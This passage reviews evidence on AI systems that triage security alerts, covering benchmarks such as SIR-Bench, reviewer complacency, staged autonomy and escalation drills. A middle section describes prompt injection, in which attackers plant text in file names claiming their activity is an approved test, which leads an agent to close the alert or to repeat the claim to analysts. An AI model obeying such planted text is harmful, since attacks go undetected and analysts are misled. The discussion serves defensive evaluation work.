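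Ndichu and colleagues reviewed research from 2015 to early 2026 on AI that filters, ranks, groups or explains security alerts. They graded 87 core studies by where the evidence came from:

| Tier | Source of the evidence | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real SOC alerts, or use in a working SOC | 9 |
| 2 | Public benchmarks, or simulations with explicit attack scenarios | 65 |
| 3 | Small or synthetic data sets, simplified simulations, or no measured results | 13 |

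The tiers describe how realistic each study's setting was. A tier 2 study may be better designed than a tier 1 study and easier for others to repeat.

Six of the nine tier 1 studies are peer-reviewed tests of a system on an organisation's real alerts, and their results are mostly good. One system cut false alarms by 53 per cent, and another caught 99.6 per cent of the most critical alerts. DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once, cut analysts' workload by about 90 per cent. Members of the survey team co-wrote four of the six studies, but their colleagues graded those four.

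The other three are weaker evidence about whether a system works. Microsoft tested its own Security Copilot assistant on 149 novice analysts, who worked about 26 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurately with it. A study of analysts' questions to a chatbot measured neither speed nor accuracy. Yang and colleagues counted alerts at a supercomputing centre and did not test a system. Therefore, none of the 20 studies of generative AI was a peer-reviewed test in a working SOC.

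The 78 studies in the lower tiers relied mainly on a few public data sets. About two-thirds of the filtering studies used two collections of network traffic, which contain no alerts from a SOC's own tools. Ndichu and colleagues found no public data set that combines analysts' verdicts with how long each took, what the analyst looked up and what the organisation's systems were for. Researchers can't use data like these to find out why a handoff failed.

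Most of the studies (55 of 87) also had no handoff to examine, because the software screened alerts without any feedback from a person while it ran. A test that uses real alerts can still be an unrealistic test of the escalation path, since a researcher can replay last year's alerts through new software without paging anyone.

The count of nine leaves out some recent work. Ndichu and colleagues closed their search in April 2026. They mention AACT, a triage system that ran in a real SOC, but they learned of it too late to include it.

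### SIR-Bench, a test built from real incidents

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, built one of the more realistic tests at Amazon Web Services. They took 129 incident patterns from the company's anonymised response records and turned them into test cases as follows:

1. Software sets up a cloud environment like the one in the original incident.
2. It carries out the attack from a separate account, with the steps in their original order but closer together.
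3. It matches those steps to the resulting log entries, which gives a list of facts that a thorough investigator should find. Security engineers then correct the list.
4. A language model writes variations with different names, regions and techniques. Engineers rejected about 15 per cent of these as unrealistic or too thin on evidence.

The 794 cases comprised 475 attacks and 319 instances of harmless activity that looked suspicious. The company's AI agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks, missing 14. It correctly rejected 73.4 per cent of the harmless cases, so about 266 of every 1,000 harmless alerts would still reach a person. The paper's results for each type of attack imply a rejection rate of only 69 per cent, or about 310 harmless alerts per 1,000 reaching a person. The two rates should agree, so the 73.4 per cent figure should be treated with some caution.

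Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with tier 2 analysts, who they say typically detect 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. These figures come from "SOC operational data", and the analysts did not work through the 794 cases used to test the agent. The share of attacks that analysts detect in daily work is also hard to know, because nobody can count the missed attacks that never came to light. The agent did well on this test, but the comparison can't establish that it did better than people would have.

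The investigation reports matter as much as the verdicts, because a person who takes over a case starts from them. In the attack cases, the agent found 41.9 per cent of the facts that required searching beyond the alert. The results by attack type again imply a lower figure, about 34 per cent. An analyst woken by a correct page would often be missing more than half of the relevant evidence. The scoring compares wording, so it may have missed some facts that the agent phrased differently. The agent still averaged more than five new facts per case, which gives the analyst a much better start than the alert alone.

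### Too many attacks in the test

Attacks made up 60 per cent of the SIR-Bench cases, so about 84 per cent of the agent's escalations were real attacks. If only 1 per cent of alerts were attacks, fewer than 4 per cent of escalations would be real at the same error rates. Someone who approved every containment request would usually be right in the test, but would mostly isolate healthy machines when attacks were that rare. The benchmark may better represent cases that have already reached Amazon's incident responders, since its patterns came from their records.

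Smaller tests have the same problem, and they also have too few cases. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on a set of 100 alerts, half of them attacks, and a set of 35 alerts, five of them attacks. A model that misses 40 per cent of attacks would still catch all five about one time in 13.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a demonstration with six synthetic alerts. The AI agent caught all four attacks, while a set of fixed rules caught three (75 per cent), a difference of one alert. The reported drop in average triage time, from 7.5 to 6 minutes, was simulated.

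### Missing logs, wrong clocks and undocumented changes

Test environments usually have complete logs and accurate clocks. Antipov (2026), in the Russian article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, writes that AI investigators in ordinary companies encounter one server whose clock runs slow, another that records local time without a time zone, and a third that stopped sending logs long ago.

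Suppose a stolen account signs in at 02.14 and copies files at 02.30, but the file server's clock is an hour slow. The copying then appears at 01.30, before the sign-in, and an agent may treat the events as unrelated and never page an analyst. If it does page one, the handoff record will show the events in the wrong order, and the analyst will probably look for an earlier intrusion that never happened.

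SIR-Bench suggests how missing logs affect an agent's performance. Its agent could read only CloudTrail, which records commands sent to Amazon's cloud but not what programs do inside a machine. The agent rejected 83 per cent of false alarms about misconfigured systems, but only 48 per cent of those about malicious files. A security operations centre with similar gaps would pass about half of its false alarms about files to an analyst, who would need separate access to each machine to settle them.

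Undocumented systems and changes can also lead a model to flag routine activity as an attack. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. One manager's language model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers. Nobody had told the model that the backups were scheduled. Another participant blamed such failures on "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data".

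In SIR-Bench, every false alarm had a harmless explanation that a thorough investigation could find. In a real company, the explanation may exist only in an administrator's memory. Antipov gives the example of a new service that appears on ten servers at once. The software can match the alert to a change request if the administrators filed one; otherwise, the analyst on call has to wake one of them to ask. The same poor records can also prevent the software from identifying whom to page or what will stop working if it isolates a server.

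### Bursts of alerts and text written by attackers

SIR-Bench scores each case separately, but a real intrusion can set off many alerts at once. One intruder at the supercomputing centre caused more than 1,000 alerts. AIDA, the triage system described earlier, takes about 13 seconds per alert, so a single copy would need about three and a half hours to process them. Fifty copies in parallel could finish in under five minutes, but they might send hundreds of escalations to the same two analysts.

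Grouping related alerts is the obvious remedy, but none of the 30 studies that Ndichu and colleagues classify as work on grouping reached tier 1. The main evidence that grouping helps with real alerts comes from DeepCASE, which they classify as a filtering system. A SOC that relies on grouping to protect its night staff should therefore check how its software behaves when hundreds of alerts arrive together.

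Live alerts also contain text that attackers chose, such as file names, email subjects and the browser name sent with a web request. An attacker can hide instructions for the AI in that text, a technique called prompt injection. For instance, an attacker might write in a file name that the activity is an approved security test. The agent might then close the alert, or repeat the attacker's claim in the handoff record the analyst reads, as though it had checked it.

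Researchers have rarely tested alert-screening systems against an attacker who adapts to them. One exception is R-CAID, which looks for attacks in records of what programs do. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.99 normally and 0.94 against deliberate evasion, so a system can resist evasion well, at least in a benchmark. Begimher and colleagues leave prompt injection to future work. Thurner and colleagues did not ask participants about prompt injection, but many raised it themselves.

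### A reviewer who is busy, asleep or locked out

In a product demonstration, the person who reviews the AI's findings is awake, logged in and expecting an attack. SIR-Bench and ALERT-BENCH include no such reviewer, and their evaluations end with the agent's report or verdict.

In live operation, the person who receives an escalation may sleep through the page, or acknowledge it and read the record 20 minutes later. An analyst at home may understand the case but find that the links to the evidence open only on the office network, or that the account they are using can't isolate a server. Making the triage software more accurate doesn't fix any of these problems.

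Reviewers may also check less as they get used to the software. A manager in Thurner and colleagues' study expected analysts to stop checking an AI that usually works: "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" This was a prediction, but a few other participants admitted that they did not always verify the output. A short trial may miss the problem because people tend to check a new tool more carefully while they know someone is assessing it.

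Responders may also have less time than the rota allows for. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, incident responder Matt Bromiley describes an intruder who went from exploring a network to moving between machines within minutes. He warns that "on-call rotations assume some attacker dwell", meaning they depend on the attacker taking a while.

### What speed and closure figures leave out

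Vendors often advertise how quickly their software triages an alert and what share of alerts it closes. Both measures help manage a queue, but they cover only the start of the escalation path.

| Measure | Part of the path it covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time to triage | From alert to verdict | Nobody answers the page |
| Share of alerts closed | Alerts that never reach a person | Some of the closed alerts were attacks |
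| Time per investigation | Triage, and perhaps part of the analyst's reading | The analyst misunderstands the case or can't act |
| Time to respond | Depends on when the clock stops | The clock stops before anyone contains the attack |

In the invented night-time attack at the start, triage took three minutes of a 35-minute response. Software that cut this to ten seconds would reduce triage time by 94 per cent, and a vendor could truthfully say so. The whole response would still take just over 32 minutes, and the attacker would still reach the file servers at minute 30.

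Closure rates can mislead even more. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, software that closes every alert has a closure rate of 100 per cent and is right 99.99 per cent of the time. A buyer who sees only these two figures can't tell it from an excellent product.

Averages can also hide a slow handoff. Suppose software closes 95 per cent of alerts in one minute each, and the other 5 per cent wait an hour for a person. The average is just under four minutes, but an hour is long enough for a typical attacker to break out.

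Ndichu and colleagues propose a fairer measure of speed, which they call net investigation velocity:

$$\text{NIV} = \frac{T_{\text{manual}}}{T_{\text{infer}} + T_{\text{verify}} + T_{\text{switch}} + T_{\text{residual}}}$$

One measure of the time an AI saves is the time an investigation takes by hand divided by the total time it takes with the AI. That total includes the AI's running time and the time an analyst spends checking its work, switching between tools and finishing what remains. A ratio above 1 means the AI saves time. For example, if an investigation takes 15 minutes by hand, and with the AI it takes one minute of running time, six of checking, two of switching and three of finishing, the ratio is 15/12, or 1.25. Counting only the AI's running time would make it seem 15 times faster. The ratio leaves out the time a case waits for a person to pick it up.

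Speed is also a poor guide to quality. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 3CX breach to argue that an AI agent needs stronger evidence before it closes an alert. 3CX's own check of its infected app quickly gave a clear but wrong answer, and would have counted as a success if judged by triage time.

### What users report

In the 2026 SANS AI survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 78 per cent were actively using AI in their security work, up from about half the year before. But 63 per cent reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. The common complaints were false alarms, trouble with new kinds of attack, and confident but wrong answers.

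About two-thirds of respondents said that AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said it had happened more than 20 times. One mistake a year is not alarming for someone who consults an AI every day, and a human colleague might do worse. But the true number is probably higher, because people can report only the mistakes they noticed, and an attack that the AI wrongly cleared may never be discovered.

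Other surveys give much lower figures for adoption. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports in November that 39 per cent of respondents to a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs, had the technology in full production. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) cites research by the security company Flashpoint suggesting that only 25 per cent of security teams have actively deployed AI. The surveys asked different people different questions. Using a chatbot to tidy up incident notes, for example, may count as active use in one survey but not as full production in another.

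Dropzone also found that 55 per cent of alerts are never investigated, and that only 2 per cent of organisations fully investigate every alert. Dropzone sells automated investigation, so it has an interest in that result, but the result fits the staffing arithmetic above. It is also the best argument for accepting an imperfect agent, because software that misses some attacks may still be a large improvement when nobody would otherwise investigate the alerts.

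*Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports that most SOC staff find their work more satisfying with AI, including those who say it is holding back their skills. Almost all of Thurner and colleagues' participants found language models helpful for summarising reports about new threats, and many valued help with unfamiliar logs. They were much warier of letting a model judge incidents, and most preferred an assistant to an autonomous system. Bromiley sees the same pattern in the SANS results, where practitioners were comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack was real.

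### What happened in live deployments

The largest published record of live use is in *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), which examines 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 per cent were about computer commands, typically what a command does, and another 22 per cent were requests for help with writing. Use grew from fewer than ten questions a day to more than 30, though about 600 of the 3,090 questions came from one analyst.

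Analysts asked the model for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 per cent of their questions. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. That may be true, but analysts also had little reason to ask for a verdict, because the model had no access to the SOC's systems and company rules barred them from giving it confidential data. They might ask more often if the model could search the logs.

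In the study, analysts kept returning to the language model voluntarily during real investigations, which is good evidence that such a model can help at the "understand" stage. An analyst alone at night might benefit even more from a quick explanation of an unfamiliar command. But Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the model's answers were correct or made investigations faster.

More recent deployments have given AI a larger role. The University of South Florida's agent investigated alerts itself, and analysts reused most of its drafts. But Banstola and colleagues had researchers on hand throughout to answer questions and refine the agent, so its success may depend partly on support that most buyers of a commercial product won't have.

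Two other 2026 papers describe how researchers introduced AI tools inside a working SOC. In *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues developed a companion platform with the staff of one SOC. Two of these researchers also worked on the South Florida study. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* describes tools that researchers built with analysts and adjusted as they watched the analysts work. It contrasts this approach with an earlier AI tool that explained its outputs but saw little use and did not make analysts more accurate.

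Thurner and colleagues heard about several commercial successes. A company with more than 150,000 employees uses a language model for part of its incident response, including "impossible traveller" alerts, where one account signs in from two distant places within too short a time. Another SOC was still testing automatic report-writing at the time of the interview and later put it into production. A third built a tool to examine more than 300 phishing emails that had got past its filters, and its analyst was "pleasantly surprised" by the results. These are participants' own accounts and come without error rates, but they show that some SOCs trust AI with real cases.

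Forecasts are less useful because they can't show how existing pilots have gone. The headline of Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026) reports a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 70 per cent of SOCs will pilot AI agents and only 15 per cent will see results. The article is sponsored content by an employee of Prophet Security, which sells such agents.

The live studies mostly involve analysts who were already at work and chose to use the AI. In the South Florida and eSentire deployments, the AI could not page anyone or contain an attack. The studies give good reason to expect that AI can help an analyst who has opened a case, but they don't show whether a SOC's software will page the right person overnight.

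## Testing the escalation path

A SOC can't rely on published studies alone, so it has to test its own escalation path. It should give new triage software permissions in stages and keep drilling the whole path, including the people, for as long as the software is in use.

### From replay to limited autonomy

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The software investigates past alerts from stored logs | Whether it would have caught the attacks the SOC knows about | How it handles attacks nobody discovered, or how people respond |
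| Shadow mode | The software judges live alerts, but its decisions have no effect | False escalations per day, and how it copes with missing logs | Whether anyone would answer its pages |
| Approval | The software proposes actions and a person accepts or refuses each one | How long people take, and how often the proposals are wrong | What happens when the software acts with nobody watching |
| Limited autonomy | The software takes a few reversible actions alone | How much disruption its mistakes cause | Whether it could safely take more drastic actions |

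A fair replay gives the software only the information available when the alert arrived. Old tickets often contain the answer because analysts added their conclusions later. Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting alerts by date when testing filters, for example by tuning on the oldest 70 per cent and testing on the newest 30. A random split could put alerts from one intrusion in both parts, and the software might then do well only because the tuning data included that attack. Replay takes little enough effort to repeat after every change of model or prompt.

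Shadow mode measures false escalations quickly, since a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day collects 280,000 in four weeks. It is much worse at measuring missed attacks. If real attacks arrive at random about once every 20 weeks, as at the supercomputing centre, four weeks have only an 18 per cent chance of including one. The SOC therefore needs to add seeded alerts to the live queue, artificial alerts for which it already knows the right answer. Analysts shouldn't see the software's verdicts during this stage, so that their decisions remain an independent comparison.

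At the approval stage, the share of the software's proposals that people accept is a poor measure of accuracy, because about half the analysts in Microsoft's trial agreed with false malicious verdicts. Somebody should check a sample of accepted proposals a few days later, when more evidence is available.

Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes "shadow" shifts, in which new engineers receive copies of pages but aren't responsible for them. Some teams then let the newcomer take the pages while an experienced colleague diagnoses each problem independently and changes nothing. Similarly, when a SOC first lets software isolate laptops on its own, an analyst could investigate each case before reading the software's explanation.

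### When to move forward and when to step back

These thresholds are suggestions for a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day:

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Replay to shadow mode | The software catches every known attack, or engineers have explained and fixed each miss |
| Shadow mode to approval | For four weeks, analysts have time to read all the false escalations, and the software escalates at least 57 of 60 seeded attacks |
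| Approval to limited autonomy, one action at a time | Later review finds 300 proposals for that action in a row to be right, and staff have practised reversing it |

Even with 57 out of 60, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent. The 300-proposal test is stricter than the earlier cost rule, which would isolate a laptop at a 4 per cent chance of attack if nobody answered. That makes sense at the start, because nobody has yet checked the probabilities used in the rule. For signing users out, where a mistake wastes a minute, 30 proposals might be enough. A SOC may never see 300 proposals to isolate a server, which is a good reason to leave that decision with people.

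The SOC should suspend an automatic action the first time the software takes it outside its written terms. If the software takes a second wrong action of the same type within a month, the SOC should require approval for that action again. After introducing a new model, prompt or log source, the SOC should repeat the replay tests and then run the software briefly in shadow mode, because the earlier results came from a different system. The duty analyst needs the authority to reduce the software's autonomy without asking anyone. Actions will then have to wait for a person again, so the SOC may need someone extra on call until engineers have fixed the problem.

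Recording why each attempt failed helps engineers decide what to fix. Barbieri and colleagues' software labels a malformed report differently from a valid report of no attack. Engineers can fix malformed reports by changing the prompt or the parser, whereas a wrong finding may mean that the model is too weak or lacked evidence. The software also keeps each investigation's queries and running time, and the researchers suggest using these records to decide whether to promote an agent. But small trials can't justify much autonomy. The best model in their tests contained all six attacks, and six successes out of six are consistent with a failure rate of 39 per cent.

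### How many tests are enough

If a path fails at a true rate $f$, the chance that $n$ independent drills all succeed is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the drills leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well once there are about 30 drills.

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
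|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |

If a SOC has one failure in 30 drills, its true failure rate could be as high as 15 per cent. It would then need many more drills, about 470 in total with no second failure, to rule out a rate above 1 per cent.

Running 300 full drills at one a week would take nearly six years, and by then the SOC would have replaced much of its software and many of its staff. The drills also have to resemble the conditions that matter, because thirty successes on weekday afternoons are almost no evidence that the escalation path works at 4 a.m. on a Sunday.

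Automatic tests of single parts can run many more times. A program that sends a test page to a spare phone every hour completes 300 tests in under two weeks. Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), an account of Google's disaster tests, recommends that teams test routine failures and on-call handoffs continuously, and that the company save its large exercises for complicated scenarios and the connections between teams.

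Random audits of closed alerts face a harsher version of the same problem. If 1 closed alert in 10,000 hides an attack, the chance that a random sample of 500 contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 0.05$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a missed attack, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 closed alerts, which would take 7,500 hours at 15 minutes each. Finding no attacks in a sample of 500 is also weak reassurance, because up to 0.6 per cent of closed alerts could still be attacks. For a system that closes 10,000 alerts daily, that would be about 60 missed attacks a day.

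Random audits are still worth doing because they can reveal common mistakes that nobody thought to test for, such as a closure rule that covers too many machines. The SOC also needs seeded attacks to measure how often it misses attacks. Sixty seeded attacks give a rough miss rate within weeks, but only for the kinds of attack that the testers thought to imitate.

### Seven end-to-end drills

The pass marks below suit a SOC that wants to contain an intruder on a laptop before the average breakout time of 29 minutes.

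| Drill | Measurement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A seeded alert travels from the detector to a completed action | Time from the test event to confirmed isolation | 20 minutes, with the right laptop isolated |
| An unannounced page at night | Time to acknowledgement, and to a correct first note | 5 minutes and 15 minutes |
| The first responder is absent | Time until someone else takes the case | 10 minutes, with no outside help |
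| The paging service is dead | Time until the duty analyst answers on the backup channel | 10 minutes |
| Normal login fails | Time until the analyst can isolate a test machine through emergency access | 15 minutes, with both required pages sent |
| Three incidents arrive within ten minutes | Time until every case has an owner, and the order in which people handle them | 10 minutes, with the most urgent case contained before its deadline |
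| The SOC cancels an alert halfway | Share of people who opened the alert and have seen the cancellation, and any actions taken after it | Everyone within 5 minutes, and no later actions |

A seeded test alert has to start at the detector. For example, an engineer might use a spare laptop to run a harmless program that imitates a password-stealing tool. Typing a fake ticket into the queue is easier, but it skips detection and triage. Google recommends timing each stage of the response. A 20-minute total doesn't show whether a page went unanswered for ten of those minutes.

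The organiser should send the night test page at a random hour and skip anyone who has already dealt with a real incident that night. The person who wakes up should get the same time off or pay as for a real page.

To test what happens when a responder is absent, the organiser can privately ask the first person on the rota to ignore the page. Google also bars key experts and leaders from some tests. In one test, a simulated earthquake cut off the company's headquarters, and a system for tracking approvals moved successfully to another site. The system was useless there because all the approvers, and everyone who could change the list of approvers, were at headquarters.

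The same exercise shows why a paging service outage should have its own drill. Google's other offices had to take over the pages, but staff could redirect them only through a system that the simulated earthquake had knocked out. During this drill, someone in the SOC must watch the real queue by hand, because a real alert would otherwise reach no one.

Google ran a drill in which engineers used their emergency credentials while the normal access controls were down. The company's detection team confirmed that the right alert fired and that the request was legitimate. If a drill doesn't test detection, a team could confirm that its emergency account works without learning that a thief could use it unnoticed.

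Drills with many people can expose ordinary problems. In one of Google's drills, more than 100 people found the emergency communications plan, but the emergency conference line could hold only 40 callers. On another call, someone put the conference on hold, and everyone else heard the hold music.

The cancellation drill tests for the fault at Kenwood, where the principal acted on an alert that reviewers had already withdrawn. The organiser should cancel the alert after the analyst has acknowledged the page and before anyone acts. If the software still isolates the laptop, it isn't checking the case's status before acting.

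Running each drill once a quarter gives 28 drills a year, but only four of each kind. Four clean results still allow a failure rate as high as 53 per cent in that kind of emergency, so the drills are much more useful for finding faults than for showing that none remain. *Failure Is Not an Option (2015)*, an attendee's notes from a workshop on Google's tests, gives the success metric as "FAILURE". If everything goes well, the organisers are supposed to ask whether the test was too easy.

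### Checking the reviewers

To test whether reviewers check the software's verdicts, a SOC has to plant wrong ones, because a reviewer can approve a correct verdict without checking it. Bono made wrong verdicts convincing by borrowing explanations from similar emails. For instance, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. A SOC could restage an old attack on test machines, label it benign, and attach the explanation from a harmless alert of the same type.

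In a blind second review, another analyst judges the same case without seeing the verdict of the software or the first analyst. A third person settles disagreements. Two analysts can agree and both be wrong, so the agreement rate means little without results from seeded cases, where the right answer is known.

Analysts in Microsoft's trial caught far fewer attacks when they saw a false benign verdict than when they worked without the agent. To have a good chance of detecting a gap that large, a SOC needs about 40 planted errors reviewed with the verdict visible and another 40 reviewed without it. A single analyst might see five planted errors a year, far too few to judge that person's work, so the results should go to the whole team and stay out of performance reviews.

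Analysts who discover a planted error by accident may start to doubt the software's correct verdicts, or suspect that their managers are trying to catch them out. It is better to tell the team in advance that some verdicts will be false, without saying which, and to reveal each one soon after the analyst has decided. The warning probably makes analysts more careful than usual, so the results will slightly overstate their normal performance.

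Frequent drills can also slow the response to a real attack, because analysts may assume it is another drill. If a SOC runs one convincing drill a week and faces one real attack every 20 weeks, an analyst who assumed that every convincing intrusion was a drill would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The SOC can limit this problem by keeping most seeded alerts small and running full drills monthly at most. Analysts should also be required to treat every case as real until the organiser tells them otherwise.

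The SOC needs to keep seeded cases out of its incident statistics and any system that learns from analysts' decisions. A triage model trained on planted attacks could learn to recognise the SOC's tests.

### Marking a drill so that it can be stopped

An organiser must be able to recognise a drill immediately, while the analyst must not. Writing "test" in the alert would spoil an unannounced drill, and it would also give real intruders a word to put in their file names. A safer arrangement keeps the marker outside the alert:

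1. The organiser enters the case number, the test machines and the end time in a register outside the SOC's systems, and names a controller who follows the drill throughout.
2. The seeded alert carries an ordinary case number.
3. If someone working on that case tries to act on a machine that isn't in the register, the software phones the controller. The controller either stops the drill or confirms that the analyst may have found a real attack. If the controller doesn't answer within a minute, an easily reversible action goes ahead.
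4. To stop the drill, the controller changes the status of the case, phones everyone who has opened it and gets each person to confirm.
5. At the end time the drill stops by itself. The controller then removes the test programs and restores any access the drill had blocked.

During a drill, the controller has to step in before an analyst calls the police, warns customers or shuts down payments. People outside the organisation should never have to guess whether a message is real. *Failure Is Not an Option* describes Google's rules, which require clear labels on drill messages and give real emergencies priority over simulated ones. A SOC that runs unannounced drills can leave the label off the page sent to the analyst but include it on any message sent outside the organisation.

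The stopping procedure needs its own test. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an exercise in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out which services depended on it. Within minutes, staff and customers lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test at once, but their rollback failed because nobody had tried it in a test environment. They restored access by another method within an hour. Google now requires engineers to test the rollback procedure before an exercise of that size.

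### How Google, NIST and the EU run their tests

| Programme | Where it takes place | Who knows in advance | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's disaster tests | Live systems, over several days each year | Staff know about the event, but some outages come without notice | A central command centre |
| NIST's exercises and tests | A meeting room, a simulated environment or working systems | Normally the participants | The exercise director, or any member of the test team |
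| The EU's threat-led tests | Live systems, for at least 12 weeks | A small control team, top management, the testers and the authority | The leader of the control team |

Google has run its disaster tests, known as DiRT, since 2006. Each test needs a technical review and a plan for undoing its effects. Teams can exempt a service they already know would fail, since they would learn nothing from breaking it, but the service then counts as having failed.

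Google's teams also practise without disrupting real systems, in a weekly role-play called the Wheel of Misfortune. One engineer prepares a scenario, often from a real outage, and two others act as the people on call. They explain what they would check or change, and the organiser tells them what they would find. A session takes 30 to 60 minutes. The exercise suits a SOC that wants to rehearse rare decisions, such as shutting down a payment system, but it doesn't test whether an alert would reach the people on call.

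NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), which is still in use, distinguishes three activities. In a tabletop exercise, people discuss what they would do. In a functional exercise, they carry out their duties in a simulated environment. A test measures whether a system or procedure works in conditions as close as possible to normal operation, for instance whether a call tree reaches everyone within a time limit. The guide suggests training people and holding a tabletop exercise before a functional one. An organization can then find out that people haven't read the plan without running an expensive drill.

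Grance and colleagues advise notifying participants well before a test. This is safer and fairer to staff, but a call tree works better when everyone expects the call. An announced test can confirm that the phone numbers are right, but checking that people answer requires an unannounced one.

The EU takes the opposite approach for large banks, stock exchanges and other important financial firms. Under DORA, its law on digital resilience in finance, these firms must undergo tests in which hired attackers imitate real criminal or state groups. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the rules for these tests. The firm's defenders, including its SOC, are not supposed to know about the test, because staff who knew would be "more observant and alert than during normal working conditions".

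A test involves at least three attack scenarios. If the defenders detect the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, and the authority has to approve it. The control team must also contain the defenders' response if it escalates too far, and the team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens data or important services. The firm has to assess the harm its own defenders might do, as well as the harm from the testers. For example, a SOC could cause an outage by disconnecting a payment system to stop the simulated attack.

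After the test, the control team tells the defenders what happened. Both sides write reports, and within ten weeks of the end of the attack they replay it together, step by step. The replay is probably the most useful part for an escalation path, because the two sides' timelines show how far the attacker got while a page went unanswered or a manager considered a request. The firm must then submit a plan that gives the root cause of each weakness and names who will fix it.

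These tests are weakest at the top of the path, because the control team will usually step in before the defenders shut down a major service. The firm then doesn't find out how long that decision would have taken, though it can rehearse the decision separately in a tabletop exercise. The control team may also help testers who get stuck, so the time the testers take to reach their target doesn't show how long a real attacker would need.

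### Do drills improve real responses?

There is good evidence that drills find faults. Google's simulated earthquake revealed that pages couldn't be redirected, and in its first disaster exercise only one person could find the emergency communications plan and join the right call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't establish that people would do better in a real emergency.

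The evidence from real emergencies consists mostly of Google's own accounts. During the failed database test, engineers didn't follow the company's incident procedure, which was only a few weeks old. About a year later, faulty automation began wiping servers at small sites around the world. This time, engineers followed the procedure quickly and moved all traffic to other sites within an hour. Google credits its incident management programme and training for the response. But the procedure had also improved in that year, and the two emergencies were very different, so it is impossible to tell how much the practice contributed.

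In another real outage, Google's backup communications and alternative access tools worked well, but engineers weren't familiar enough with the tools and needed to test them more often. This modestly supports holding drills for emergency access in particular, since practice can plausibly fix unfamiliarity.

Official guidance is cautious about the benefits of testing. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) gives high priority to finding improvements through tests and exercises, but says only that they "may provide helpful information" and prepare staff for future incidents. A 2023 Google presentation lists faster handling of real incidents as an aim of the company's disaster tests but gives no figures. Google's training guide says that no amount of hypothetical practice fully prepares an engineer for being on call.

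None of these documents compares teams that drill with similar teams that don't. A single SOC could hardly make the comparison because it has too few real attacks. A group of several hundred organisations could randomly assign some members to monthly drills and others to yearly ones, then compare their responses to real incidents. Until someone does this, the strongest reason to run drills is that they find specific faults, which helps only if somebody fixes them.

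### Measures for live use

Between drills, a SOC can follow the health of its path with four measures. The targets are again suggestions.

| Measure | How to count it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pages answered in time | Share of urgent pages that any responder acknowledges within 10 minutes, including pages nobody answers | 99%, by day and by night |
| Slowest 5% of responses | The time from alert to confirmed containment that 95% of urgent cases beat | 30 minutes |
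| Correct decisions on seeded alerts | Share of seeded attacks contained, and share of harmless seeded cases closed without disruption | 85% and 80% |
| Time to reverse a wrong action | From the moment the software acts until the person or service is working again | 30 minutes for a laptop |

The SOC should report the first measure separately for day and night. If 90 per cent of pages arrive by day and staff answer all of them in time, the overall figure can be 97 per cent even when three in ten night pages go unanswered.

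The slowest responses matter more than the average, which can look safe even when a few cases wait for hours. The figures must include cases that are still open, or they will miss the worst ones. In a month with only 20 urgent cases, the slowest 5 per cent is a single case, and reading its file is more useful than plotting it on a chart.

The 85 per cent target for seeded attacks assumes that the software escalates 95 per cent of them and that people recognise and contain 90 per cent of those. Attacks and harmless cases need separate figures, because a team could contain every seeded attack by isolating every machine it was asked about.

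The time taken to correct a wrong action has to be measured from when the software acts. Suppose the software wrongly isolates a laptop at 6 p.m. on Friday, the owner phones the help desk at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the laptop is working again by 9.10. The help desk's records would show a ten-minute repair, but the laptop was cut off for more than 63 hours.
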